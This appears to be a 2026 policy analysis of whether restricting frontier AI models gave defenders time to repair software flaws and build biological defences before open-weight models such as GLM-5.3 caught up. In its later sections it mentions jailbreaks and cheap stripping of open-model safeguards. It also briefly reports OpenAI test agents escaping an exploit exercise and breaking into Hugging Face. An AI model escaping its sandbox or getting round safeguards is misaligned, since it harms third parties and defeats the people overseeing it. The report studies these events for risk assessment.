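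The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. The 629 on the dashboard covers every reported flaw for which a fix later appeared, whether or not the maintainer replied. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two and concludes that VulnCheck used the less favourable count. The choice of count affects the trend even more, because the dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By that measure, maintainers had fixed 208 more flaws by November, rather than 15.

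Timing may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only some weeks after the fix. But details of most of the 421 flaws that maintainers had fixed by early September should have been revealed by 2 November, when the ledger still marked only 217 as fixed. The definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) do not explain the discrepancy. The larger number is probably more accurate, but outsiders cannot check all the fixes it counts.

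VulnCheck's percentage is also misleading because its denominator includes every candidate. Maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of the candidates. Anthropic and its reviewers still have to process most of the others.

The complaint about wasted time has more support. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May he spent hours on five flaws that Anthropic's process had labelled as confirmed, and found that one was real, with low severity. By November he had received another 45 reports. Of the 34 whose status VulnCheck gives, nine were still undecided. Of the other 25, 19 (about three quarters) were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity.

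The 94.2 per cent on the dashboard is consistent with this because it covers only the candidates that outside firms reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total. It also counts a flaw as real if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how useful an unchecked report is to a volunteer. Claude also overrates the danger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high severity, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers.

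Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many from all sources. Attackers can now read about those flaws before they are fixed.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller search than Anthropic's, checks every flaw before reporting it and includes a demonstration. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 findings, which are spread across 15 projects. Cornelißen averaged eight findings per project and Anthropic seven and a half, so the number of reports per project does not explain the higher fix rate. Better checking might explain it, but Cornelißen may also have chosen projects with more responsive maintainers.

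In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk. The ledger partly solves this problem because each entry contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not changed its description of the flaw. But the ledger covers only open-source software, so nobody outside the programme can check the partners' 10,000 findings.

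VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated. It attributes 442 of this year's CVEs, the entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the total. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. But attackers exploit few published flaws in general. Krebs reports that 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared this year on the US government's list of exploited flaws, equal to about 0.65 per cent of the 4,000 that Microsoft fixed. VulnCheck uses a different list, so the comparison is rough. Attacks would also be rare if defenders had repaired the flaws in time.

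### How much of the repair needed the restricted model

Mozilla provides the best evidence that Mythos Preview made a difference. Its April total of 423 flaws consisted of 271 that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. Mozilla attributes those 111 in roughly equal parts to Mythos Preview, other AI models, and older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 flaws, or nearly three quarters of the total.

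Mozilla's own tools also contributed to these results. Mozilla built its search system around Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, and had already used it to find many unknown flaws. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found over ten times as many in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had in Firefox 148. But Mozilla was improving the system at the same time, and says that better models and better techniques both mattered. Mozilla has not published a fair comparison, which would run both models through the same system on the same code.

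Elsewhere, defenders did a lot of the repair work with public models. In the three weeks before 22 May, business customers used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The two groups of flaws may differ in seriousness, but the contrast suggests that having engineers available to make repairs mattered more than access to the strongest model.

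Epoch AI counts the serious flaws published each month by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux. Before the Mythos announcement, the monthly record was about 490. The total reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. These figures cannot isolate the effect of restricted access, because several of the organisations were Glasswing partners and public models were improving in the same months. Epoch also warns that part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for bugs.

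The announcement probably caused some of that interest. Anthropic says Glasswing prompted many other organisations to search their own code with public models, a claim that is plausible even though it serves Anthropic's interests. If Anthropic had published the same warning and released the model on the same day, many defenders would still have started work, but attackers would have started that day too. The restriction gave defenders a head start, so the strongest evidence in its favour is the repairs they finished before attackers caught up.

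How many fixes met that test depends on when attackers caught up. If they caught up at the end of August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, open-source maintainers had fixed only about 421 of the flaws Anthropic had reported by then. Mozilla's busiest month for fixes came well before that date, but more than half of Microsoft's fixes this year came in September and October. If attackers caught up in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, nearly all of these fixes were released in time, although many users would not yet have installed the latest ones.

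### How many flaws are left to find

Rescorla argued that repairing a flaw protects people only if attackers would otherwise have found it. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that a strong model could find, and defenders fix 300. If attackers find flaws at random, 70 per cent of those they find will still be exploitable. If their models tend to find the same flaws as the defenders' models, the share could be much lower. The overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find therefore matters more than the total number of flaws.

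The overlap also gives a way to estimate the total. If one team finds $n_1$ flaws, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team finds 200 flaws, another finds 100, and 20 are common to both, the formula gives an estimated total of 1,000. Teams that use similar models will find more of the same flaws than the formula assumes, so the estimate will be too low. But attackers who use those models will also find more flaws that defenders have already fixed.

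There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. In September Garrity counted 18 flaws on Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws at the time, so the 18 made up about 9 per cent if they were among them. That is close to the 7.7 per cent Ozment found for Microsoft's flaws of 2002 to 2004, although the two counts cover different delays. Garrity also cites a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. The overlap could be much higher for strong models, since GLM-5.3 repeatedly found the same unpublished Firefox flaw in Epoch's tests.

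Anthropic marked another 1,654 findings as duplicates, a label it uses when a finding turns out to be the same bug as another of its own. VulnCheck misreads these as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first. The duplicates do show that Anthropic sent some maintainers the same bug more than once. By early October it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but in November it counted only 3,225, probably in large part because it had removed duplicates.

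There is no sign that Firefox is running out of flaws to find. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer caution against using such counts to measure security, and Mozilla now lists separately many bugs it used to group together. But with a new version every two weeks, 167 fixes is about 84 a week, not far below April's 99 a week. Less than two weeks after the release, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more previously unknown flaws in Firefox, after Mozilla had spent months searching with some of the best models available.

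Microsoft's monthly totals were still rising in October. Some of the increase may come from engineers working through flaws they already knew about, but newer models also find flaws that older ones missed, and programmers add flaws as they write new code. Repairs made with Mythos Preview may therefore do little against an attacker with a much stronger model.

Defenders can avoid this race by removing a whole class of flaws at once. In recent years, security researchers reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with shared objects in the browser's JavaScript code. Mozilla stopped fixing these cases one by one and locked the objects by default. It later found many attempts to escape this way in the logs of its AI searches, and the change had blocked all of them. Mozilla also plans to scan new code as programmers add it, so that fewer new flaws reach users.

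## What biological defences can be built in one or two years

A model can help fix the software flaws it finds, but if it helps someone make a dangerous virus, defending against that virus requires physical work the model cannot do, such as installing ventilation and vaccinating people. A model might help scientists design a vaccine, but that step is already quick. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) puts it at 24 hours once they have the virus's genome. Testing the vaccine, manufacturing it and giving it to people take far longer, and a better model does much less to speed up those steps.

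### What Esvelt wanted delay for

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that perhaps 30,000 people had the training to assemble a virus from published instructions. He thought they could not start a pandemic because nobody had yet publicly identified a virus likely to cause a new one. He was writing about biotechnology in general rather than AI.

He wanted to keep it that way while governments built defences. A treaty would ban the experiments that identify such viruses, and institutions would be liable for disasters their research made possible. Every company that makes DNA to order would check what it was selling and to whom, which he thought could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Governments would set up systems to detect new pathogens early and stop people from catching them. Esvelt's delay would last until these defences worked,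 whereas the one or two years discussed earlier seem to be based on how long a restriction can hold.

He considered delay necessary because some attackers want mass death and no threat of punishment will deter them. His example was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had a trained virologist working on biological weapons until his arrest in 1995.

Esvelt also cites figures for how quickly advances in biotechnology spread. Other laboratories typically reproduce an advance after one year, undergraduates after five, and high-school students after 12 or 13. AI advice could help the undergraduates and high-school students do so sooner. Withholding that advice can at best preserve the old timetable, which helps defenders only if they use the time to build defences.

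### Ten months to repair DNA screening

One biological defence is the software that many sellers of synthetic DNA use to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. Defenders have already had to repair it in a hurry. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether free AI tools for designing proteins could produce versions of a toxin that the software would miss. They worked only on computers and made no toxin. Almost all of their designs passed the screening.

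Horvitz took a paper on the results to a workshop that October, where a White House biosecurity official advised him not to distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Wittmann and Horvitz's project page, *The Paraphrase Project*, dates their internal report to 27 October 2023. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says the group then adopted the procedures that computer emergency response teams use for newly discovered software flaws. They told the DNA companies and the makers of screening software, and decided case by case who else needed to know. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says the team worked discreetly for ten months on a patch, which then went to DNA companies around the world.

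The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* made the work public in December 2024, about 14 months after the internal report. The repaired tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the designs that computer analysis had judged most likely to work. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for others to reproduce, and published a fuller one on 2 October 2025. Researchers must apply for access to the sensitive details.

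The repair has held up so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of four repaired tools. Two did well unchanged. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous designs and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both improved. The paper also cites a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and get past the repaired screening. But all four tools depend on some resemblance to known sequences, so they will fail if AI learns to design working proteins with almost none, and their replacements are not ready for use.

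This case shows that biologists can use a temporary delay to build defences, but it differs from restricting a model. The design tools were freely available before and throughout the work. The team withheld its discovery that the tools could defeat screening. An attacker could have discovered this independently at any time, much as one can rediscover a software flaw.

It was also about as easy as biological defence gets, because a small group of cooperative companies controlled the software and could distribute a patch without building anything. The work still took ten months, longer than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones at hacking.

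### Making screening compulsory

Better software for screening DNA orders only helps at companies that screen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies had software for voluntary screening by the mid-2000s. In 2022, Esvelt estimated that members of the main industry group supplied about 80 per cent of the world market, but nobody checked that they followed its standard.

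On 5 November 2026, the United States made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research money. Scientists with federal grants in the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that a government laboratory has tested. New benchtop machines must not run any job that such software has not approved. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy came 15 months after its deadline and takes full effect in October 2027, more than two years after that deadline. Many companies had already screened orders voluntarily for almost two decades.

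Private laboratories are still exempt. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier early in its next term, with binding rules a year later, in early 2028 if everything goes to plan. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

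王 (2026) reports further doubts in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Esvelt welcomes the policy but finds some of its key terms vague. The bioengineer Drew Endy is unsure whether the laboratory that must enforce it will get enough money. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

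The people working on screening do not expect to finish within two years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also sets a goal for 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those recognised a given dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would be stopped 72 per cent of the time. That is a real obstacle, especially if the supplier calls the police, but far from a hundredfold reduction in successful orders.

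More people might help as much as more time. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, by the American think tank IFP, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on the problem full-time.

Screening is also a form of delay. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated service of the kind Esvelt called for. It says that screening may prevent widespread access to pandemic agents for many years before advances in protein design gradually weaken it. A year of restricted AI could therefore lead to several more years of restricted access to dangerous DNA, but people would still need the other defences by the time those years ended.

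### Wastewater, respirators, clean air and vaccines

Most wastewater monitoring tests for particular pathogens. Esvelt proposed reading all the genetic material in sewage from airports and aircraft, and searching for any sequence that was becoming exponentially more common. This could reveal a virus nobody had seen before. He estimated the cost at under $1 billion a year for all 328 American ports of entry, or as little as tens of millions for a basic network at the world's main air hubs.

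Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow fast. If infections double every three days, an alarm raised two weeks sooner comes when there are about 25 times fewer infections. The method exists, and a few airports could probably start within months. A national system would take longer. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) still discusses how to build, finance and govern one. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the American system as structurally unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of threat.

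**Protective equipment.** Esvelt's priority was to keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare running, which takes roughly a tenth of the population. He wanted these workers to have respirators that were comfortable enough to wear for a whole shift and powered, so that they blow filtered air into the mask. Nobody had developed a suitable model by 2022, though he thought it required no fundamental advance. He estimated that a stockpile would cost under $300 a person. Respirators protect against any airborne virus, so a government can buy them before it knows the threat. It could order existing models on the first day of a restriction, but a new design would need development, testing and a production line.

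**Indoor air.** Better ventilation removes viruses from a room, but it is expensive to install and often noisy. Esvelt placed more hope in lamps that emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which kills viruses but hardly penetrates skin or eyes. By his figures, each 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 per cent of the pathogens in the air. If $d$ is the dose that removes 90 per cent, the share that survives a dose $D$ is

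$$10^{-D/d}.$$

The lamps' effectiveness depends heavily on how bright they are allowed to be. In 2022 one professional body allowed a daily skin dose of 478 millijoules per square centimetre, and another allowed 23. If a lamp spreads the permitted dose evenly over eight hours and the air receives as much as the skin, it removes 90 per cent of airborne pathogens in about one to two minutes under the higher limit and 21 to 42 minutes under the lower one.

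The stricter body wanted several new safety studies before it would change its limit. Esvelt also proposed a year-long trial that would install lamps at many workplaces, switch them on at a random half, and compare infections. Two years might be enough for the research if all went well, but then someone would have to fit the lamps in millions of buildings. At 2022 prices, the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres.

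The first Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. The American government and the G7 have since aimed to cut this to 100 days. Esvelt thinks that is still too slow, because the omicron variant infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced. He expects a virus released in several airports at once to spread faster.

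This seems a little too dismissive, and Gronvall's wish for more vaccine funding is reasonable. Three quarters of Americans had not caught omicron by day 100, and a vaccine could still have helped many of them. But the 100 days start only when somebody identifies the virus, and they cover development, not distribution. During a two-year restriction on AI, scientists can build factories, plan trials and work on vaccines against whole families of viruses, although Esvelt warns that a competent attacker might engineer a virus to evade those vaccines. They can't spend the two years developing the right vaccine, because they don't yet know which virus it should target.

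The sorting below is a rough estimate. The times for screening come from actual projects, and the other times are based on how much testing, manufacturing and installation remains.

| Time needed | Defences that fit |
|---|---|
| Up to six months | Buying respirators that factories already make; sampling wastewater at a few more airports |
| Six months to two years | Repairing a known weakness in screening software; phasing in a screening rule that is already written; a basic wastewater network at major air hubs; safety studies of germicidal lamps |
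| More than two years | Screening by nearly all suppliers worldwide; new respirators for all essential workers; germicidal lamps in most buildings; stockpiled vaccines against whole virus families |

If open models trailed closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, only the defences in the first row could reliably be built in the time available. A restriction that somehow held for two years would also allow time for those in the second row. Most of the defences that could stop a pandemic by themselves are in the third row.

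### How much AI helped novices in a real laboratory

The value of withholding AI help with biology also depends on how much that help adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block answers about dangerous biology.

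Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Among those with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

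So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19 per cent to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, from about 7 per cent of people to about 12, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36 per cent of the time. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but it does little to rule out a smaller benefit.

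The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The models it tested often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model, which suggests that people were struggling with manual skills that are easier to learn by watching. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. Models probably help novices more now, but the trial gives no basis for estimating how much more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

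The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project. On the other hand, the trial tested novices, whereas Esvelt was worried about trained scientists, who can tell when a model is wrong and might gain more from using one.

AI is also getting better at design, where manual skill matters less. *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for detecting AI-enabled pathogens, notes that the US National Academies said in April 2025 that AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. That September, researchers published the first working genomes written by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. The genomes closely resembled natural ones, so existing screening could recognise them.

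### Safeguards in closed and open models

Closed developers restrict biological help mainly by screening what people ask, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Participants in the trial used models without the classifiers that do this screening, so they had at least as much help as screening could have withheld in mid-2025. That was probably a modest amount for a novice in a laboratory.

The tests of GLM-5.2 described earlier suggest that open-weight models have much of the same textbook knowledge as the best closed models, with fewer restraints. The tests don't show whether open-weight models can guide someone through difficult laboratory work as well as those closed models can.

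Open models have been measured to trail closed ones by three to ten months in general ability. If they trail by no more than that in biology, then by this summer people could download models about as capable as those in the trial. Hong's result may therefore be a better guide to what novices can do with this year's open models than to what they could do with the closed models that developers restrict.

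Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* lists safeguards for developers, including output filters, training models to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge from them, and staged release. Once a model's weights are public, only removing knowledge has much chance of lasting. But a DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever model the customer used, so screening still works after an open model matches the restricted ones.

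## Attacks observed as open models caught up

If a restriction protects people while it lasts, attacks should do more harm once anyone can download a model with the restricted ability. Open models reached that level in hacking on 28 August 2026 at the earliest, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and may not have fully reached it until Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. There were many serious attacks that autumn, but investigators can seldom tell which model an attacker used.

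### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and promised to release the weights in about two weeks. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

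Z.ai used the time to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. The safeguards included training the model to refuse malicious tasks and adding systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. The company limited the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

Outside testers had done much of their work before the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. On 14 August Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 were critical or high severity according to Axios, but only medium to high according to ChinaTechNews. Anthropic had found in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. The software makers therefore had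 just enough time to write a typical fix, and their users had almost no time to install it, unless Z.ai had warned the makers well before the announcement.

The delay also did not cover the whole model family, so part of the ability Z.ai was withholding was available anyway. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which appeared while the full model's weights were still unavailable, reports that Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a version less than half the size. Anthropic later found that Flash could assemble a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder.

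The two weeks did little to make the downloaded model safer. Most of the new safeguards ran on Z.ai's servers, so only the refusal training came with the downloaded file. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past this training in most of Anthropic's tests, while the same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. By the end of September people were sharing versions of GLM-5.3 without any safeguards. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200.

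### Tests after the release

Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview 410 attempts each at the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 other tasks, which required taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed all of them. Vonk also describes how an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 attack a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision. The model combined several previously unknown flaws into a web page that read files from the visitor's computer.

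Testers without Anthropic's commercial interest agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open-weight models, although Barry's index still put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. In September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found it more than twice as good at writing exploits as GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

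In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios and refused none. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate exercise in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. Remembering the original code helps a model spot a planted change but not a flaw that was already there, so tests of this kind overstate how well the model would find real flaws. The 13 scenarios have less of this problem because the model had to work its way through simulated networks.

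### What is known about the attacks

**Criminal forums.** Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to jailbreak GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release in June, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios. Sometimes they only had to claim that they wanted to protect their company from password-guessing attacks. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of its hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In this case, the open-weight model is known, and it made misuse easier. But the forum discussions don't show that attacks took place, and the same consultant said that many of the AI-made exploits and malware researchers had seen in real use were not very good.

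In the week GLM-5.3 was announced, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Such agents are harnesses that can run on a closed model as easily as on an open one, so this description doesn't identify the model. The attackers can't have used a downloaded copy of the full GLM-5.3, because its weights were not yet public.

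**ConnectWise.** Microsoft attributes a breach of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, to a group aligned with China. The group used ARTEX, an open framework for running AI agents that test security, against more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), another AI-written summary, reports that the group made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. The login rate averages little more than one attempt a minute per organisation. Automation helped the group attack so many organisations at once, but guessing logins does not require a model that can write browser exploits.

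**PHP2Shell.** The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, leaked in October before a fix was ready. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) links attacks on targets in four countries to Chinese hackers, who compromised 24 firewalls. At a European government body, attackers reached password hashes and the secrets behind its login codes, and left signs of an AI agent, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Those signs would look much the same whether the agent used an open or a closed model. The leak may have mattered more than the type of model, since every attacker could learn from it where to look.

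**GitLab.** Another October flaw, in the code-hosting software GitLab, let attackers run programs on a server without logging in. Arghire (2026) reports in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* that hackers used it against the Alpine Linux project. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026), Alpine rebuilt its server and found that upgrading GitLab had still left it exposed, because the flaw was also in its copy of the programming language Ruby.

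Some commentators called the month "Black October". Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, lists eight incidents from about a week. In one, somebody posted Linux flaws in the wrong group chat. In another, the Indian company eMudhra, which certified the identity of websites, had used secret keys so simple that one was the number 4. A researcher says Claude cracked them with a single request. Attackers did not need an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview for cases like these.

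None of these attacks can be traced with confidence to a particular open-weight model. At most, they show that attackers now use agents in real operations and that open-source tools make this easier.

### How many flaws attackers exploited

More than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported by the French technology site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

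If the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays steady while the total grows, the number exploited grows too. At 1.4 per cent, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 recorded flaws, or 1,400 of 100,000. If defenders had found and repaired all the additional flaws before anyone could use them, the number exploited would have stayed at about 700, and the share would have fallen to 0.7 per cent.

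Doubling the number of exploited flaws does not necessarily double the harm. A gang with a fixed staff might use more flaws without attacking more victims, and one flaw in a common firewall can do more damage than a hundred in obscure programs. Investigators may also have become better at noticing exploitation.

The annual total also doesn't show when the increase happened. The 1,400 flaws exploited by mid-November average about 133 a month. If GLM-5.3 raised that rate by 10 per cent from September, it would have added about 33 flaws in two and a half months. Random variation alone could easily move the count for that period by 18 in either direction, so a rise of this size would be hard to distinguish from chance, especially as the number was already growing quickly. Monthly figures would clearly show a rise of 50 per cent.

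One small comparison favours the defenders. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 flaws and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. At the exploitation rate for all flaws, the number would be about six. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 20. Early repair might explain the difference, but so might the kind of software Anthropic searched, or the short time attackers have had to exploit the newest flaws.

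It is not yet clear whether ransomware attacks or financial losses rose after August. Both would be better measures of harm than a count of flaws, but a single theft can dominate a loss total. In late October, for example, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suspended withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that the cryptocurrency industry is a poor guide to new kinds of harm because it has such a long history of hacks.

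### The argument over a quiet September

Chmura had predicted in April that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws within months (*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). After the release of GLM-5.2, Saxe forecast a black market in access to open models without safeguards (*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*). Three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

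*GLM-5.3*, a post on the hosting company Donweb's blog, notes that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. Lambert argued at the time that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He expected more incidents, but thought risk would accelerate rather than jump suddenly. After the attacks later in October, he still mostly held this view, though he was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of repair.

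Lambert's inference doesn't account for the many flaws that defenders repaired in the almost five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. A quiet September could mean that the danger was always small or that the delay worked. It can't show what would have happened in April, when neither Mozilla nor Microsoft had made most of this year's repairs.

Six weeks is also a short time. WannaCry took 59 days to appear, and on 6 October the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for 39 days. The model needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, so most criminals would have had to rent hardware and build tools before they could use it. The model's page recorded 410,074 downloads in one month, but the count doesn't separate downloads by security teams from those by ransomware gangs or automated systems.

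Many attacks could succeed without the public learning which model the attackers used. If investigators could identify the model in one attack out of 50 on average, there would be a 13 per cent chance that they had identified it in none of 100 attacks. The real rate is unknown and may be lower, because an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer. Companies that sell closed models can search their logs for abuse and publish what they find, so public reports probably overstate closed models' share of attacks.

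Closed models also cause harm. OpenAI's test agents escaped from an ExploitGym exercise this summer and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. Closed models could therefore account for part of any rise in AI-assisted attacks.

### What the next year could show

Monthly counts of exploited flaws and losses for each kind of software would help to judge which of the competing views is right. Most of the evidence on this autumn should be available by mid-2027.

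| View | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Delay reduces harm | After an open release, attacks rise less against systems that defenders repaired during the window than against similar ones they did not, and longer windows precede smaller rises |
| Delay only postpones harm | Attacks rise by about as much after each open release, however long the window was |
| Delay hurts defenders more | Organisations without early access suffer more attacks during the window, and fewer once they can download an equivalent model |
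| The ability mattered little | Attacks do not rise after an open release, even against systems that nobody repaired |

The comparison in the first row needs care because companies with early access are mostly rich ones that repair their software quickly anyway. Suppose attackers exploited 50 flaws a quarter in each group's software before GLM-5.3, and a year later exploited 70 a quarter among companies with early access and 100 among the others. The gap of 30 would support the case for delay only if the two groups had followed similar trends before April.

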